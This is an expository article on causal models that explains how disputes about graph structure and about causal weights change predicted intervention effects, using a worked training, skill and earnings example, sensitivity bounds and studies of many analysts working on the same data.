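# Disagreement about causal structure and about causal weights: what each does to predictions of interventions

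## Causal graphs, weights and interventions

A causal model is a mathematical description of which variables in a system affect which others, and how strongly. People build such models to predict the results of interventions, such as how a drug would affect patients who do not yet take it or how a training scheme would affect participants' wages. Past records alone cannot answer these questions. Pearl (2009) states as a golden rule in *Causal inference in statistics* that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational studies do not test. Two analysts with the same dataset but different assumptions can therefore predict different results from the same intervention, even if neither makes a calculation error.

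The assumptions behind a predicted effect concern either causal structure, meaning which variables directly cause which, or causal weights, meaning the strengths of those effects. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) formalizes this division by defining a causal theory as a graph together with a set of parameters compatible with it. Analysts can disagree about the graph or the parameters, and either dispute can show up as a disagreement about the predicted effect. Tracing that number back to its assumptions requires some vocabulary.

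Much of the vocabulary dates from the 1920s, when the geneticist Sewall Wright began drawing arrows between variables alongside his equations. Economists adopted the equations in the 1940s. From the 1980s, computer scientists, epidemiologists and philosophers combined the diagrams and equations into a general theory of intervention.

### Graphs and equations

Suppose a labour economist has measured training (X), skill (Z) and earnings (Y) for many workers. A natural first guess is that training builds skill and employers pay for skill, which can be drawn as X → Z → Y.

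The drawing is a causal graph, or DAG (directed acyclic graph). It consists of variables joined by arrows, with no way to follow the arrows from a variable back to itself. An arrow from X to Z means that X is a direct cause, or parent, of Z. A sequence of arrows that all point the same way is a directed path, and every variable that can be reached from X by a directed path is a descendant of X. Whether a cause is direct always depends on which variables are in the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes. If the economist added a variable for the certificate that employers look at, some or all of the effect of skill on pay might run through it.

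A causal graph cannot contain loops, but it can still represent the feedback that is common in economies. The usual method, described in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), is to index variables by period, so that income this year affects spending next year, which affects income the year after.

Most of the assumptions in a causal graph come from the arrows its author left out. As Pearl explains, an arrow only allows for an effect, whose size is estimated from the data, whereas a missing arrow fixes that effect at zero. The chain X → Z → Y (training → skill → earnings) has no arrow straight from X to Y, so whoever draws it assumes that training affects earnings only through skill. They also assume that there is no hidden common cause, meaning an unmeasured variable (perhaps family background) that affects both training and earnings.

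Behind the graph stands a set of structural equations, one for each variable. For the chain, in linear form, they are:

X = U_X
Z = aX + U_Z
Y = bZ + U_Y

Each U represents all other influences on its variable, and the assumption of no hidden common causes becomes the assumption that the U terms are independent of one another. The numbers *a* and *b* are the causal weights. If *a* is 0.5, one more unit of training gives a worker half a unit more skill. In each equation, the variables on the right-hand side determine the variable on the left, not the reverse. The last line can be rearranged as Z = (Y − U_Y)/b, but this does not mean that a pay rise makes people skilled. Wright added arrows to his equations to rule out that reading.

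Causal weights can be coefficients or conditional probabilities, depending on the system. Ambuehl and colleagues compare two systems that share the same three-variable chain. One is linear with normally distributed errors. In the other, every variable is 0 or 1 and a parent shifts the probability of a 1, so the weights are conditional probabilities, such as the chance of high earnings given high skill. Two people can therefore agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about the weights.

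### What an intervention does

A causal graph breaks a joint probability distribution into small pieces. The chain rule of probability lets anyone write P(x, z, y) as P(x) · P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), whatever the causal facts. Under the graph X → Z → Y the last piece gets shorter, because training carries no further information about earnings once skill is known:

P(x, z, y) = P(x) · P(z | x) · P(y | z)

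In general there is one factor for each variable, and it is the probability of that variable given its parents.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside and so cuts X off from its usual causes. In the equations, the line for X gives way to the constant x. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear. In the factorised distribution, one deletes the factor for X and puts the value x wherever X occurs in the others:

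P(z, y | do(X = x)) = P(z | x) · P(y | z)

This is the truncated factorisation, and it yields an interventional distribution. The same method works for any variable. If the economist could set skill directly, the factor P(z | x) would drop out, leaving P(x) · P(y | z), so the intervention would change earnings but not past training. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, trace the formula to work by Robins in 1986 and note that others later rediscovered it under other names.

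The recipe depends on modularity, the assumption that the surviving factors do not change when somebody intervenes. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption does not always hold in real systems, since giving a treatment may change how a patient behaves or how the outcome is measured. Similarly, people might learn less from a compulsory course than from one they chose, in which case intervening on X would also change P(z | x).

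*A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) uses a thermometer to show why P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(X = x)) differ. The needle points up exactly when the sun is up, so the probability of sun given a raised needle is 1. If someone pushes the needle up by hand, the probability of sun remains at its prior value of 0.5. Conditioning on X = x selects the cases that happened to have that value, along with whatever caused it, while intervening sets X to x in every case.

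Wang and colleagues use job training as a more realistic example of the same gap between an observed difference and the effect of an intervention. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half the population is motivated, and 80% of the motivated enrol, compared with 20% of the rest. Suppose also that the course raises the chance of having a job from 60% to 70% for the motivated and from 30% to 40% for the others. Four in five of those who enrolled are motivated, so 64% of them have jobs (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40), compared with 36% of those who didn't enrol. The observed difference is 28 percentage points. But 55% would have jobs if everybody enrolled and 45% if nobody did, so the effect of the intervention is 10 points.

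### Adjustment sets

Holding motivation fixed corrects the comparison in that example. This means comparing the enrolled with the rest within each motivation group, then averaging the differences in proportion to each group's share of the whole population. Motivation here forms an adjustment set, meaning a set of variables to hold fixed so that comparing outcomes across values of X gives the causal effect of X.

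The graph determines which variables qualify. The best-known test, Pearl's back-door criterion, requires the adjustment set to contain no descendant of X and to block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it as a chain (→ M →) or a fork (← M →). A collider, where two arrows meet (→ M ←), blocks the path by itself, but holding it or one of its descendants fixed can open the path. When every variable in the graph has been measured, the parents of X are always a valid adjustment set.

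In the chain X → Z → Y, training (X) has no parents, so nothing needs to be held fixed and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). Adjusting for skill (Z) would be an error, because training works through skill. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, calculates that in such a chain the regression slope of Y on X falls to zero once Z is held fixed, however large the true effect.

### Total effects in linear models

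The total effect of X on Y is the change in the expected value of Y when an intervention raises X by one unit. In a linear model, it is found by multiplying the weights along each directed path from X to Y and adding the products. For the chain, substitution gives Y = b(aX + U_Z) + U_Y, so a one-unit increase in X adds *ab* to Y. If training also had a direct arrow to earnings with weight *c*, the total effect would be *ab* + *c*.

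In *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment*, Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2019) give an example with six variables, in which the fourth affects the sixth both directly and through the fifth. The total effect is the direct weight plus the product of the two weights on the indirect path. The fourth and sixth variables also share a remote common cause, but this does not contribute to the effect. Henckel and colleagues prove that a least-squares regression of Y on X and any valid adjustment set recovers the total effect of X on Y in large samples, even when the errors are not normal, and that the choice among valid sets changes only the precision.

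Wright found that the correlation between two standardised variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1), X and Y, depends on all the paths that join them without passing through a collider, whichever way the arrows point. The correlation is the sum of the products of the weights along each path. A common cause with weight *g* on X and *h* on Y adds *gh* to the correlation but nothing to the total effect of X on Y. This rule assumes a linear model. When one variable's effect depends on the level of another, direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect.

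### Graphs that fit the same data

Data can count against a causal graph, because a graph has consequences for which variables are independent. Under the chain X → Z → Y, training (X) and earnings (Y) are independent among workers of equal skill (Z). Under the collider X → Z ← Y, they are independent in the whole population but usually dependent among workers of equal skill. With a large enough sample, a researcher would be able to tell the two graphs apart.

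Other pairs of graphs cannot be distinguished by any sample. Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, and Verma and Pearl gave a criterion for this that one can check by eye. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies (the same pairs of variables joined by an arrow, in either direction) and the same unshielded colliders. A collider is a variable that two others point into, and it is unshielded when no arrow joins those two. The chain X → Z → Y, the fork X ← Z → Y and the reverse chain X ← Z ← Y are equivalent because each joins X to Z and Z to Y, and none has a collider.

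Verma and Pearl explain that P(x) · P(z | x) and P(z) · P(x | z) are equal by the definition of conditional probability, so anyone who has the weights for one of these graphs can compute weights for another that reproduce the distribution exactly. More generally, as *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) sets out, two graphs without hidden variables are Markov equivalent exactly when they can generate the same set of distributions. More data improve the estimate of the distribution but cannot distinguish between equivalent graphs, although further assumptions sometimes can. In *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, Ni (2026) reviews a family of such assumptions, including linear effects with non-normal errors, which can be enough to orient every arrow. Assuming linear effects and normal errors of unrestricted variance does not distinguish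 the graphs.

### The running example

In this example, the workers' training X, skill Z and earnings Y are standardised and jointly normal. Their correlations are 0.5 between X and Z, 0.6 between Z and Y, and 0.3 between X and Y. These are the true population values, so there is no sampling error.

An analyst who believes in the chain X → Z → Y fits it with two regressions. Regressing skill on training gives a weight of 0.5, and regressing earnings on skill gives 0.6. These weights use two of the three correlations, so the third can test the chain. By Wright's rule, the chain implies a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 between training and earnings, which matches the data. Equivalently, the slope of earnings on training with skill held fixed, (0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²), is zero. If the third correlation had been 0.40, the slope would have been about 0.13 and the chain would have failed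 the test.

The intervention do(X = 1) sets everyone's training to one standard deviation above the present average. Expected skill is then 0.5, and expected earnings are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Under do(X = 0), both are zero, so setting X to 1 rather than 0 raises expected earnings, Y, by 0.30 standard deviations. Under do(X = 1), Y is normally distributed with mean 0.30 and variance 0.91.

The fork and the reverse chain fit these correlations just as well:

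| Graph | Weights | Implied correlation of X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Z → Y | X → Z 0.5; Z → Y 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Fork, X ← Z → Y | Z → X 0.5; Z → Y 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Reverse chain, X ← Z ← Y | Y → Z 0.6; Z → X 0.5 | 0.30 |

Both the fork and the reverse chain could make economic sense. In the fork, firms pick their skilled workers for training and also pay them more. In the reverse chain, better-paid people can afford to build up skills, and those skills get them onto the course. The collider X → Z ← Y is ruled out because it implies zero correlation between training and earnings.

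A colleague who doubts the 0.30 can therefore challenge it in two different ways. She can keep the chain and dispute a weight, for example by claiming that skill raises earnings by 0.4 rather than 0.6. Or she can accept every correlation in the data but reverse an arrow. How would each change affect the 0.30?

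## Finding out what two analysts disagree about

A colleague who says "training does less than that" may be disputing a weight or an arrow in the causal graph. She may also have a different group of workers in mind, in which case the two analysts might not disagree. To find out, they can agree on the variables and the target effect, draw both graphs over the same variables, compare the causes of each variable, and only then compare the weights.

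### From the target effect to the weights

The target effect comes first because two correct analyses can give different numbers. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, write the gap between an analysis and the effect of interest as a sum:

ψ − θ = (ψ − θ′) + (θ′ − θ)

Here θ is the effect people want to know, ψ is the number the analysis would give with unlimited data, and θ′ is the causal effect that ψ equals if the analyst's assumptions hold. ψ − θ′ differs from zero only if an assumption fails, while θ′ − θ differs from zero if the analyst is estimating a different effect from the one people want to know. In a medical example, an analyst who adjusts for how ill patients were at the start may be estimating a treatment's average effect over all patients. Another analyst, who uses differences in doctors' prescribing habits, may be estimating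 the effect among patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. If the treatment helps those patients more than most, the two estimates should differ.

In the running example, 0.30 is an average over all workers. If the colleague is thinking of unemployed people, who might gain less from the course, she and the economist could both be right.

Analysts also need to define their variables carefully. Geraldo Bastías (2024) notes in *Credible Causal Inference Beyond Toy Models* that the outcome under a treatment is ill-defined if the treatment could mean different things. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines give the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful kind (LDL) and a kind they take to be protective (HDL). A diet that raises the total would then increase the risk of heart disease if it raised LDL, but reduce the risk if it raised HDL by the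 same amount. "The effect of total cholesterol" therefore has no single value for two analysts to agree on. They can split the variable or specify how the intervention will change it. They may need to do the same for "training" if one means an evening class and the other a year's apprenticeship.

Next, each analyst draws a graph over the agreed variables. Some disagreements disappear at this point. If the economist draws X → Z → Y and the colleague draws X → Y, the colleague's arrow may summarise the route through skill, and she may draw the same chain once she adds Z. A variable that only one of them has thought of, such as family background, goes into both graphs. If nobody has measured it, a double-headed arrow such as X ↔ Z can represent it as a hidden common cause.

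The graphs are then easiest to compare one variable at a time. Suppose the economist has drawn the chain and the colleague the fork:

| Variable | Its causes in the chain | Its causes in the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Training (X) | None | Skill |
| Skill (Z) | Training | None |
| Earnings (Y) | Skill | Skill |

The two analysts agree about earnings, so they can stop arguing about whether employers pay for skill. They disagree about how people get trained and how they become skilled.

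The weights come last because, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) point out in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, nobody can estimate the parameters of a causal model before settling its structure. The chain and the fork both have weights of 0.5 and 0.6, but the 0.5 is the effect of training on skill in the chain and the effect of skill on training in the fork. Two people who compared only their coefficients would wrongly conclude that they agreed. Comparing weights makes sense only for a variable that has the same causes in both graphs. If the graphs, equations and weights all match and the predictions still differ, somebody has probably made a mistake in the calculation. Ambuehl and colleagues treat reasoning within a known model as a separate task from learning its parameters or its structure.

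### Would unlimited data end the dispute?

The two analysts can also ask whether their dispute would end if they had unlimited observations of the same variables in the same population, since such data would settle only some disputes.

A dispute about a weight would end if the analysts agreed on the graph and it had no hidden common causes. The correlations in the running example are the true population values, so a colleague who accepts the chain has to accept 0.6 as the weight of skill on earnings. If she insists on 0.4, she must be making another claim. She may expect skill to raise earnings less in the place or year where the scheme will run. Or she may believe that a hidden common cause, such as motivation, inflates the association between skill and earnings, which would change the graph. That change alone would not be enough here, because a weight of 0.4 would make the correlation between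 training and earnings 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the observed correlation is 0.30. She would also need another arrow, perhaps one directly from training to earnings.

Real analysts work with samples, so plenty of disputes about weights do come down to sampling error. Disputes about structure are more mixed:

| Disagreement | Kind | Would unlimited observational data settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a weight in an agreed chain | Weight | Yes |
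| Chain or collider | Structure | Yes |
| Chain or fork | Structure | Not without further assumptions |
| The strength of an agreed hidden common cause | Weight | Often not |

The analysts can therefore use the test to decide whether to collect more of the same data or to look for an experiment or a further assumption, but not to determine whether they disagree about structure or weight.

### Missing arrows and reversed arrows

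Structure and weight are not fully distinct, because an arrow with a weight of zero has no effect and so amounts to a missing arrow. *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning* (Lu, Yuille and colleagues, 2008) explicitly treats a zero-weight arrow and a missing arrow as equivalent.

Suppose the economist leaves out the direct arrow from training to earnings, one colleague gives it a weight of 0.02, and another gives it 0.20. By definition, the economist and the first colleague disagree about structure, while the two colleagues disagree only about a weight, even though 0.02 is much closer to no arrow than to 0.20. When analysts disagree about whether an arrow exists, it is usually more helpful to put the arrow in everybody's graph and let the sceptic give it a weight of zero, so that the dispute is about the size of the weight.

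A dispute about an arrow's direction cannot be turned into a dispute about weights in this way, because no weight on X → Z turns it into Z → X. To get from the chain to the fork by adjusting weights, the weight on X → Z would have to be reduced to zero before an arrow was added the other way. At zero, the model would imply no correlation between training and skill, but both analysts accept that the correlation is 0.5. A larger model with both arrows, in which each analyst sets a different one to zero, does not solve the problem. It has a loop, so it is not a DAG, and the single correlation between training and skill cannot determine two weights.

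An analyst who denies that a hidden common cause exists can be described as giving it a strength of zero, as with a missing arrow. A hidden common cause still belongs under structure when the analysts compare graphs, because it can change which variables they need to hold fixed.

### Whether an effect exists and how strong it is

Even if a missing arrow is an arrow of weight zero, believing that an effect is absent differs from being unsure of its size. An analyst who thinks the arrow may be missing gives some probability to a weight of exactly zero, while one who is sure it exists spreads all their probability over other values. Evidence affects these beliefs differently, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum showed for the simplest possible case.

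They consider an effect E, a background cause B that is always present, and a candidate cause C. In Graph 0 only B causes E. In Graph 1 both B and C do. Psychologists had been using two measures of how people judge C, where a plus sign means present and a minus sign absent:

ΔP = P(e⁺ | c⁺) − P(e⁺ | c⁻)

causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(e⁺ | c⁻))

ΔP ("delta-P") is the rise in the probability of the effect when the cause is present. Causal power, in the version for causes that promote an effect, divides this rise by the proportion of cases that lack the effect when the cause is absent. In one illustration, a gene is active in 30 of 60 untreated mice and in 36 of 60 mice injected with a chemical. A different gene is active in 54 of 60 untreated mice and in all 60 mice injected with another chemical. ΔP is 0.1 for both chemicals. Causal power is 0.2 for the first, which apparently switched on its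 gene in 6 of the 30 mice where it would have been inactive, and 1 for the second, which apparently switched on its gene in all 6 such mice.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum prove that both measures estimate the weight on the arrow from C to E in Graph 1. Both therefore take the arrow for granted. To ask whether it exists, they define causal support:

support = log [ P(D | Graph 1) / P(D | Graph 0) ]

D is the data, and each probability is an average over all the weights the graph allows. Positive values are evidence for the arrow and negative values are evidence against it. If 20 patients take a new treatment and all recover, the support is only 1.29, since they might have recovered anyway. If another 20 patients go untreated and all stay ill, the support rises to 23.32.

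Causal support depends on sample size, while ΔP and causal power do not. In one experiment, 20 people ranked nine cards, each summarising a study of a chemical and a gene, by how likely it seemed that the chemical caused the gene to be active. On three of the cards, the gene was active in half the treated mice and none of the untreated ones, with groups of 4, 20 or 50 mice. ΔP and causal power are both 0.5 on all three cards, so neither predicts an order. But 17 of the 20 people ranked these cards by increasing sample size, as causal support predicts. On another three cards, the gene was never active in either group, and 16 people ranked the largest sample lowest. Larger samples made people more confident in the conclusion the data suggested, whether that was an effect or no effect.

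The instructions asked how likely it was that the chemical had an effect, which invites a judgment about structure. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also used causal support to explain answers to questions about strength, arguing that people often confuse the two. Lu and colleagues disagreed, and tested 74 students with a question that was only about strength. Some imagined 100 DNA strands with the gene off and estimated how many a protein would turn on, while the others imagined the gene on and estimated how many the protein would turn off. In earlier studies that asked about strength in a similar way, answers had followed causal power more closely than causal support, so people can evidently tell the two questions apart when the wording is clear. For judgments about structure, Lu and colleagues found that sample size mattered less than causal support predicts, and causal power mattered more. They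 explain this by saying that people expect causes to be few and strong, whereas causal support starts by treating every strength as equally likely.

An analyst who says "I doubt that training matters" could mean that training probably has no effect or that it certainly has a small one. Nobody disputes that smoking causes lung cancer, yet Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite a ΔP of only about 0.00083 for its effect. It is best to ask a colleague separately whether she thinks there is any effect and how large it would be if there were.

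The two measures of strength also illustrate a disagreement about functional form, the rule by which causes combine. Under ΔP, the chemical adds a fixed amount to the probability of the effect. Under causal power, the background and the chemical have independent chances to produce it. Both rules fit the data from the mice, whose gene was active in 30 of 60 cases without the chemical and 36 of 60 with it. But if 90% of another group of mice already have the gene active, adding a fixed 0.1 predicts 100% with the chemical, while independent chances predict 92% (90% plus a fifth of the remaining 10%). The graph and data are the same under both rules, so the disagreement isn't about structure, and it isn't quite about weights either, because 0.1 and 0.2 measure different things. Analysts should compare functional forms after the graphs and before the numbers. More data can help if they cover a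 range of background rates.

### Listing the graphs that an analysis rules out

Often only one analyst has a graph, and the critic has to work out what it omits. Haber, Wood and colleagues (2020) offer a systematic way to do this in *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)*. Their procedure lists the alternatives to the analyst's graph that change at least one arrow, contain no loops, and alter either the adjustment set or the number of directed paths from the treatment to the outcome.

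Some alternatives add a direct arrow or a hidden common cause. Haber and colleagues call the assumption that no such connection exists an exclusion restriction. Others reverse an arrow, along with as few of its neighbours as the rules require, and the assumption that the original direction is right is a misdirection restriction. For the chain X → Z → Y, with the total effect of training on earnings as the target, the rules yield five alternatives. The last column compares each with the correlations in the running example, assuming a linear model:

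| Change to the chain | Assumption it violates | Fit with the correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direct arrow X → Y | Exclusion | Only with a weight of zero |
| Add a hidden common cause of X and Y | Exclusion | Only with a strength of zero |
| Add a hidden common cause of X and Z | Exclusion | Fits |
| Reverse X → Z (the fork) | Misdirection | Fits |
| Reverse Z → Y (the collider) | Misdirection | Does not fit |

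The economist and her critic therefore need to discuss only two questions: whether something unmeasured, such as family background, affects both training and skill, and whether skill leads to training instead of the reverse. They don't need to discuss whether skill and earnings have a hidden common cause, because that would not change how to estimate the total effect of training.

The list omits the reverse chain X ← Z ← Y, which also fits the data, because reaching it takes two reversals and the procedure stops once a single reversal satisfies the rules. The procedure also considers additions one at a time, so it misses pairs that offset each other, such as a direct arrow with a weight of 0.1 and a hidden common cause that contributes −0.1 to the correlation. As Haber and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot identify the correct graph. It is meant to shift the burden of proof to the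 analyst, who has to give a reason for dismissing each alternative.

### What teams of analysts disagree about in practice

Real analysts also disagree about matters that no graph would show. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually large test in economics. In it, 146 research teams estimated three times how much DACA, a US programme for immigrants who arrived as children, changed the probability that eligible people worked full-time. In the first round, the teams had almost complete freedom. In the second, the organisers specified whom to count as treated and whom to compare them with. In the third, they also supplied a cleaned dataset.

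The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third. These ranges are weighted towards precise estimates; the unweighted ranges are 3.7, 4.3 and 2.7. The narrowing in the third round is suggestive at best, since the changes in variance were not statistically significant.

The shared design did not bring the teams into agreement, largely because not all of them followed it. Fewer than a third of the teams matched the definition of the treated group exactly. Some included people who had arrived at age 16, when the rule was under 16, and a few selected non-veterans instead of veterans, apparently because they misread a code. Two teams could differ in whom they included while agreeing on every causal arrow and weight.

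The 435 submissions also used 333 different sets of control variables. The choice of controls made little difference to the estimates, even though it often reflects beliefs about causal structure. Functional form seems to have mattered more. Estimates averaged 5.8 points where teams entered age as a straight line and 2.4 where they gave each age its own term, although outliers affect these averages. Huntington-Klein and colleagues warn that this ranking is probably specific to their task. Much of the variation may also be impossible to classify. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, a study of 73 teams, a catalogue of every analytical decision explained less than 2.6% of the variance in the results.

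In a similar case from epidemiology, the target effect itself was unclear. Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, gave 16 groups data from the same European survey and asked whether marital status influences heart disease and stroke. Estimates of the relative risk for never-married people, compared with married people living with their partner, ranged from 0.72 to 1.31. The main divide was between groups that looked at people at a single point in time and groups that followed them over time. When one team ran both kinds of analysis with the same definitions and controls, it got 0.76 from the single point in time and 1.10 from the follow-up.

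Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, discuss the possibility that never-married men are more likely to die after a heart attack or stroke, in which case a snapshot would miss many of them and make single life look safer than it is. They also point out that the word "influence" left room for interpretation, and one group did not think the question was causal. In their view, many analysts lack the ability to define the target effect precisely and then find a model that can estimate it under defensible assumptions. This is a good argument for making defining the target effect the first step of the procedure.

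Direct evidence on whether experts draw the same causal graph is scarce, but the same study contains a little. Three of the 16 groups used graphs to choose their controls, and Kowall and colleagues report that the graphs "varied considerably". Three graphs are too few to estimate how often experts agree, but they give no reason to assume agreement. Eight groups gave no rationale for their controls, and one cited gut feeling.

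The groups chose 14 different adjustment sets, but when one team applied them all to the same follow-up data, the relative risk ranged only from 1.10 to 1.16. Rohrer and colleagues offer an optimistic explanation, that there was little confounding to remove, and a pessimistic one, that there was so much that none of the sets came close to removing it. The similarity of the estimates doesn't show which is right. As García Meixide and Ríos Insua show, adding the same error to every analysis leaves the differences between them unchanged, so agreement is evidence only about the assumptions that differ between the analyses.

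## Tracing a disagreement about weights to the prediction

Suppose the economist and her colleague agree on the chain X → Z → Y (training → skill → earnings) and disagree only about the weight on Z → Y. The economist uses 0.6, but her colleague uses 0.4 because she expects skill to raise earnings less in the region where the scheme will run. The gap between their predictions depends on the difference between the two weights and on where the disputed arrow is in the graph.

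### One disputed weight in a linear model

In a linear model, the total effect of X on Y is the sum of the products of the weights along each directed path. Take any arrow A → B with weight *w*. Since the graph has no loops, a directed path can use this arrow at most once. Every path that does use it consists of a route from X to A, the arrow itself, and a route from B to Y. Adding up the products gives:

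total effect = (sum over paths that avoid the arrow) + (effect of X on A) × *w* × (effect of B on Y)

Nothing else on the right-hand side contains *w*, because a route that used A → B on its way to A, or after leaving B, would form a loop. The derivative of the total effect with respect to *w* is therefore:

(effect of X on the arrow's tail) × (effect of the arrow's head on Y)

A variable's effect on itself counts as 1. The total effect is a straight-line function of *w*, so the rule is exact for changes of any size.

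The arrow Z → Y has skill as its tail and earnings itself as its head, so the sensitivity is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Lowering the weight by 0.2 lowers the prediction by 0.10, from 0.30 to 0.20. An equally large dispute about X → Z would change the prediction slightly more, because the sensitivity there is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Changing that weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would lower the prediction from 0.30 to 0.18. If the colleague made both changes, she would predict 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is 0.18 below the economist's figure. This drop is less than the 0.22 total of the two separate changes because each weight has less effect when the other is smaller.

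Small disagreements can accumulate along a long path. If a chain has five arrows and one analyst sets every weight 10% lower than the other, that analyst's estimate of the total effect is 41% lower.

The sensitivity is zero if X has no effect on the variable at the arrow's tail or the variable at its head has no effect on Y. Suppose both analysts add local demand for labour as another cause of earnings. Training does not affect demand, so they can disagree about the weight on the arrow from demand to earnings and still agree about the effect of training, provided the weights along the path from training to earnings stay the same. They would still forecast different earnings in a boom.

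On a single path, the predicted effect changes sign only if a weight changes sign, but with competing paths, a change in the size of a weight can be enough. Suppose that in another labour market, training also has a direct effect of −0.25 on earnings, because people on the course miss out on work experience. The total effect is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 if the weight on Z → Y is 0.6, and 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 if it is 0.4, so the analysts would disagree about whether to run the course.

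### A bound for probabilities

When the weights are conditional probabilities, a general limit on how far the predictions can diverge can be stated using the total variation distance (TV), though no single derivative covers every case. The TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It equals half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For a variable that is either 0 or 1, it is the difference in the probability of a 1.

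Let P and Q be two analysts' models on the same graph, and let P_x and Q_x be their distributions after the intervention do(X = x). The bound is:

TV(P_x, Q_x) ≤ the sum, over every variable except X, of the expected TV between P's and Q's conditional probabilities for that variable given its parents

The expectation is over the parents' values as P predicts them after the intervention.

The proof needs only one inequality, a simple lemma in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017). Suppose two variables, A and then B, have joint probabilities P(a)P(b | a) and Q(a)Q(b | a), and define a hybrid, P(a)Q(b | a). P and the hybrid differ only in the conditional probabilities of B, so the total variation distance between them is the average, over values of A drawn from P, of the distance between P(b | a) and Q(b | a). The hybrid and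 Q differ only in the distribution of A, so the distance between them is TV(P_A, Q_A). By the triangle inequality, the distance from P to Q is at most the sum of these two distances.

We can extend this to a whole graph by listing the variables other than X in causal order, with causes before effects. B is now the last variable, and A is all the earlier ones together. Once the earlier variables are known, B depends only on its parents, so the first term is the expected distance for B. The second term is the original problem with one variable fewer. Repeating the step until no variables remain gives the bound. X contributes nothing, because both analysts set it to x.

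An event about earnings is also an event about all the variables together, so the bound covers predictions about earnings alone. For these predictions, the analysts can drop every other variable that is not a direct or indirect cause of earnings. If the outcome lies between 0 and K, the analysts' expected outcomes differ by at most K times the distance.

Suppose every variable in the chain is 0 or 1. The economist thinks that 70% of trained workers become skilled, and that 60% of skilled and 20% of unskilled workers earn a high wage. If everybody is trained, she predicts that 48% will earn a high wage (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20). The colleague thinks that only 50% of skilled workers earn a high wage, and predicts 41%. The bound is 0.7 × 10 = 7 percentage points, which equals the gap between the predictions. If the colleague also thinks that only 60% of trained workers become skilled, she predicts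 38%. The bound rises to 17 points but the gap only to 10, because being skilled changes the chance of a high wage by much less than 100 points.

Averaging over the parents' values makes the bound tighter, because a disagreement about a rare kind of worker adds little to the average. *Independent finite approximations for Bayesian nonparametric inference* (2020) gives a cruder version of the inequality that uses the largest disagreement over all values of A instead of the average. Ding, Daskalakis and Feizi (2020) prove another version in *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* that compares the joint probabilities of each variable and its parents. This version is convenient when analysts have tables of joint frequencies, but it requires doubling the sum.

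### Interactions and thresholds

In a linear model, the predicted effect of X on Y depends only on the weights along the directed paths from X to Y. Other weights can matter if causes interact. Suppose a course raises the chance of having a job by 20 percentage points for motivated people and does nothing for anyone else. Its average effect is 10 points if half the population is motivated and 6 points if 30% is. To predict the same average effect, the analysts need to agree on how common motivation is, even though the course does not affect it.

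Interactions can also turn several small disagreements into a large one. Suppose a course benefits only people who pass all ten modules, and passing one module is independent of passing the others. Someone who puts the chance of passing each module at 99% will predict that about 90% of people benefit, while someone who puts it at 95% will predict about 60%.

A threshold can have a similar effect on a single disagreement. Suppose employers promote every worker who scores above 1.00 on a test. The economist expects trained workers to average 1.02 and the colleague expects 0.98, and both expect scores to be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The economist then predicts that 66% of trained workers will be promoted, and the colleague predicts 34%. The bound still holds, because the two score distributions are already 0.31 apart in total variation. When an outcome varies little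 around its mean, a small difference in a coefficient can produce a large difference in predicted probabilities.

In a large network, analysts can use a computer to calculate how much a disputed table of probabilities could change a prediction. Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability of an event when chosen conditional probabilities can take any value. In one of their examples, an insurer offers cheaper premiums to drivers who have taken a driving class. The offer may attract less cautious drivers to the class, which would change how well attendance predicts safe driving. If the limits are close together, the analysts don't need to settle the disputed numbers.

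### Evidence from diagnostic networks

In the best-known experiments on imprecise probabilities, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (*The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, 1996) used networks that diagnose liver and bile disease. Each variable in these networks has a table of probabilities given its parents. The researchers added random noise to the tables and measured how well the networks still diagnosed test cases. Even large amounts of noise reduced performance only modestly.

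Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do numbers really matter?*, explain part of this robustness and show its limits. They prove that changing one conditional probability of a two-valued variable changes the log-odds of any query by at most as much as it changes the log-odds of that probability. Moving a probability from 0.60 to 0.50 divides its odds by 1.5, so the odds of any query change by a factor of at most 1.5. Moving one from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies its odds by about ten, so the odds of a query can change by a factor of up to about ten.

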